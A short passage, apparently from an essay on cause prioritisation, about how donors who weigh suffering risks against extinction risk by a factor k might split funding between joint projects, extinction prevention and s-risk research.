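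Projects that would probably reduce both risks, such as preventing war between great powers or keeping malevolent people out of power, deserve special attention because donors with very different values of *k* can support them together. But broad approval alone doesn't make a project worth funding. Governments and universities already work on great-power relations, so an extra grant may achieve less there than in a tiny research field.

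A funder could therefore keep separate budgets for joint projects, extinction prevention and s-risk research, and write down what would justify moving money between them. Evidence that digital minds can suffer would be a reason to spend more on s-risks, and evidence that a cheaply made pathogen could kill everyone would be a reason to spend more on preventing extinction. Someone convinced that *k* is above 99 could fund s-risk research and joint projects and leave extinction prevention to others, without opposing their efforts.
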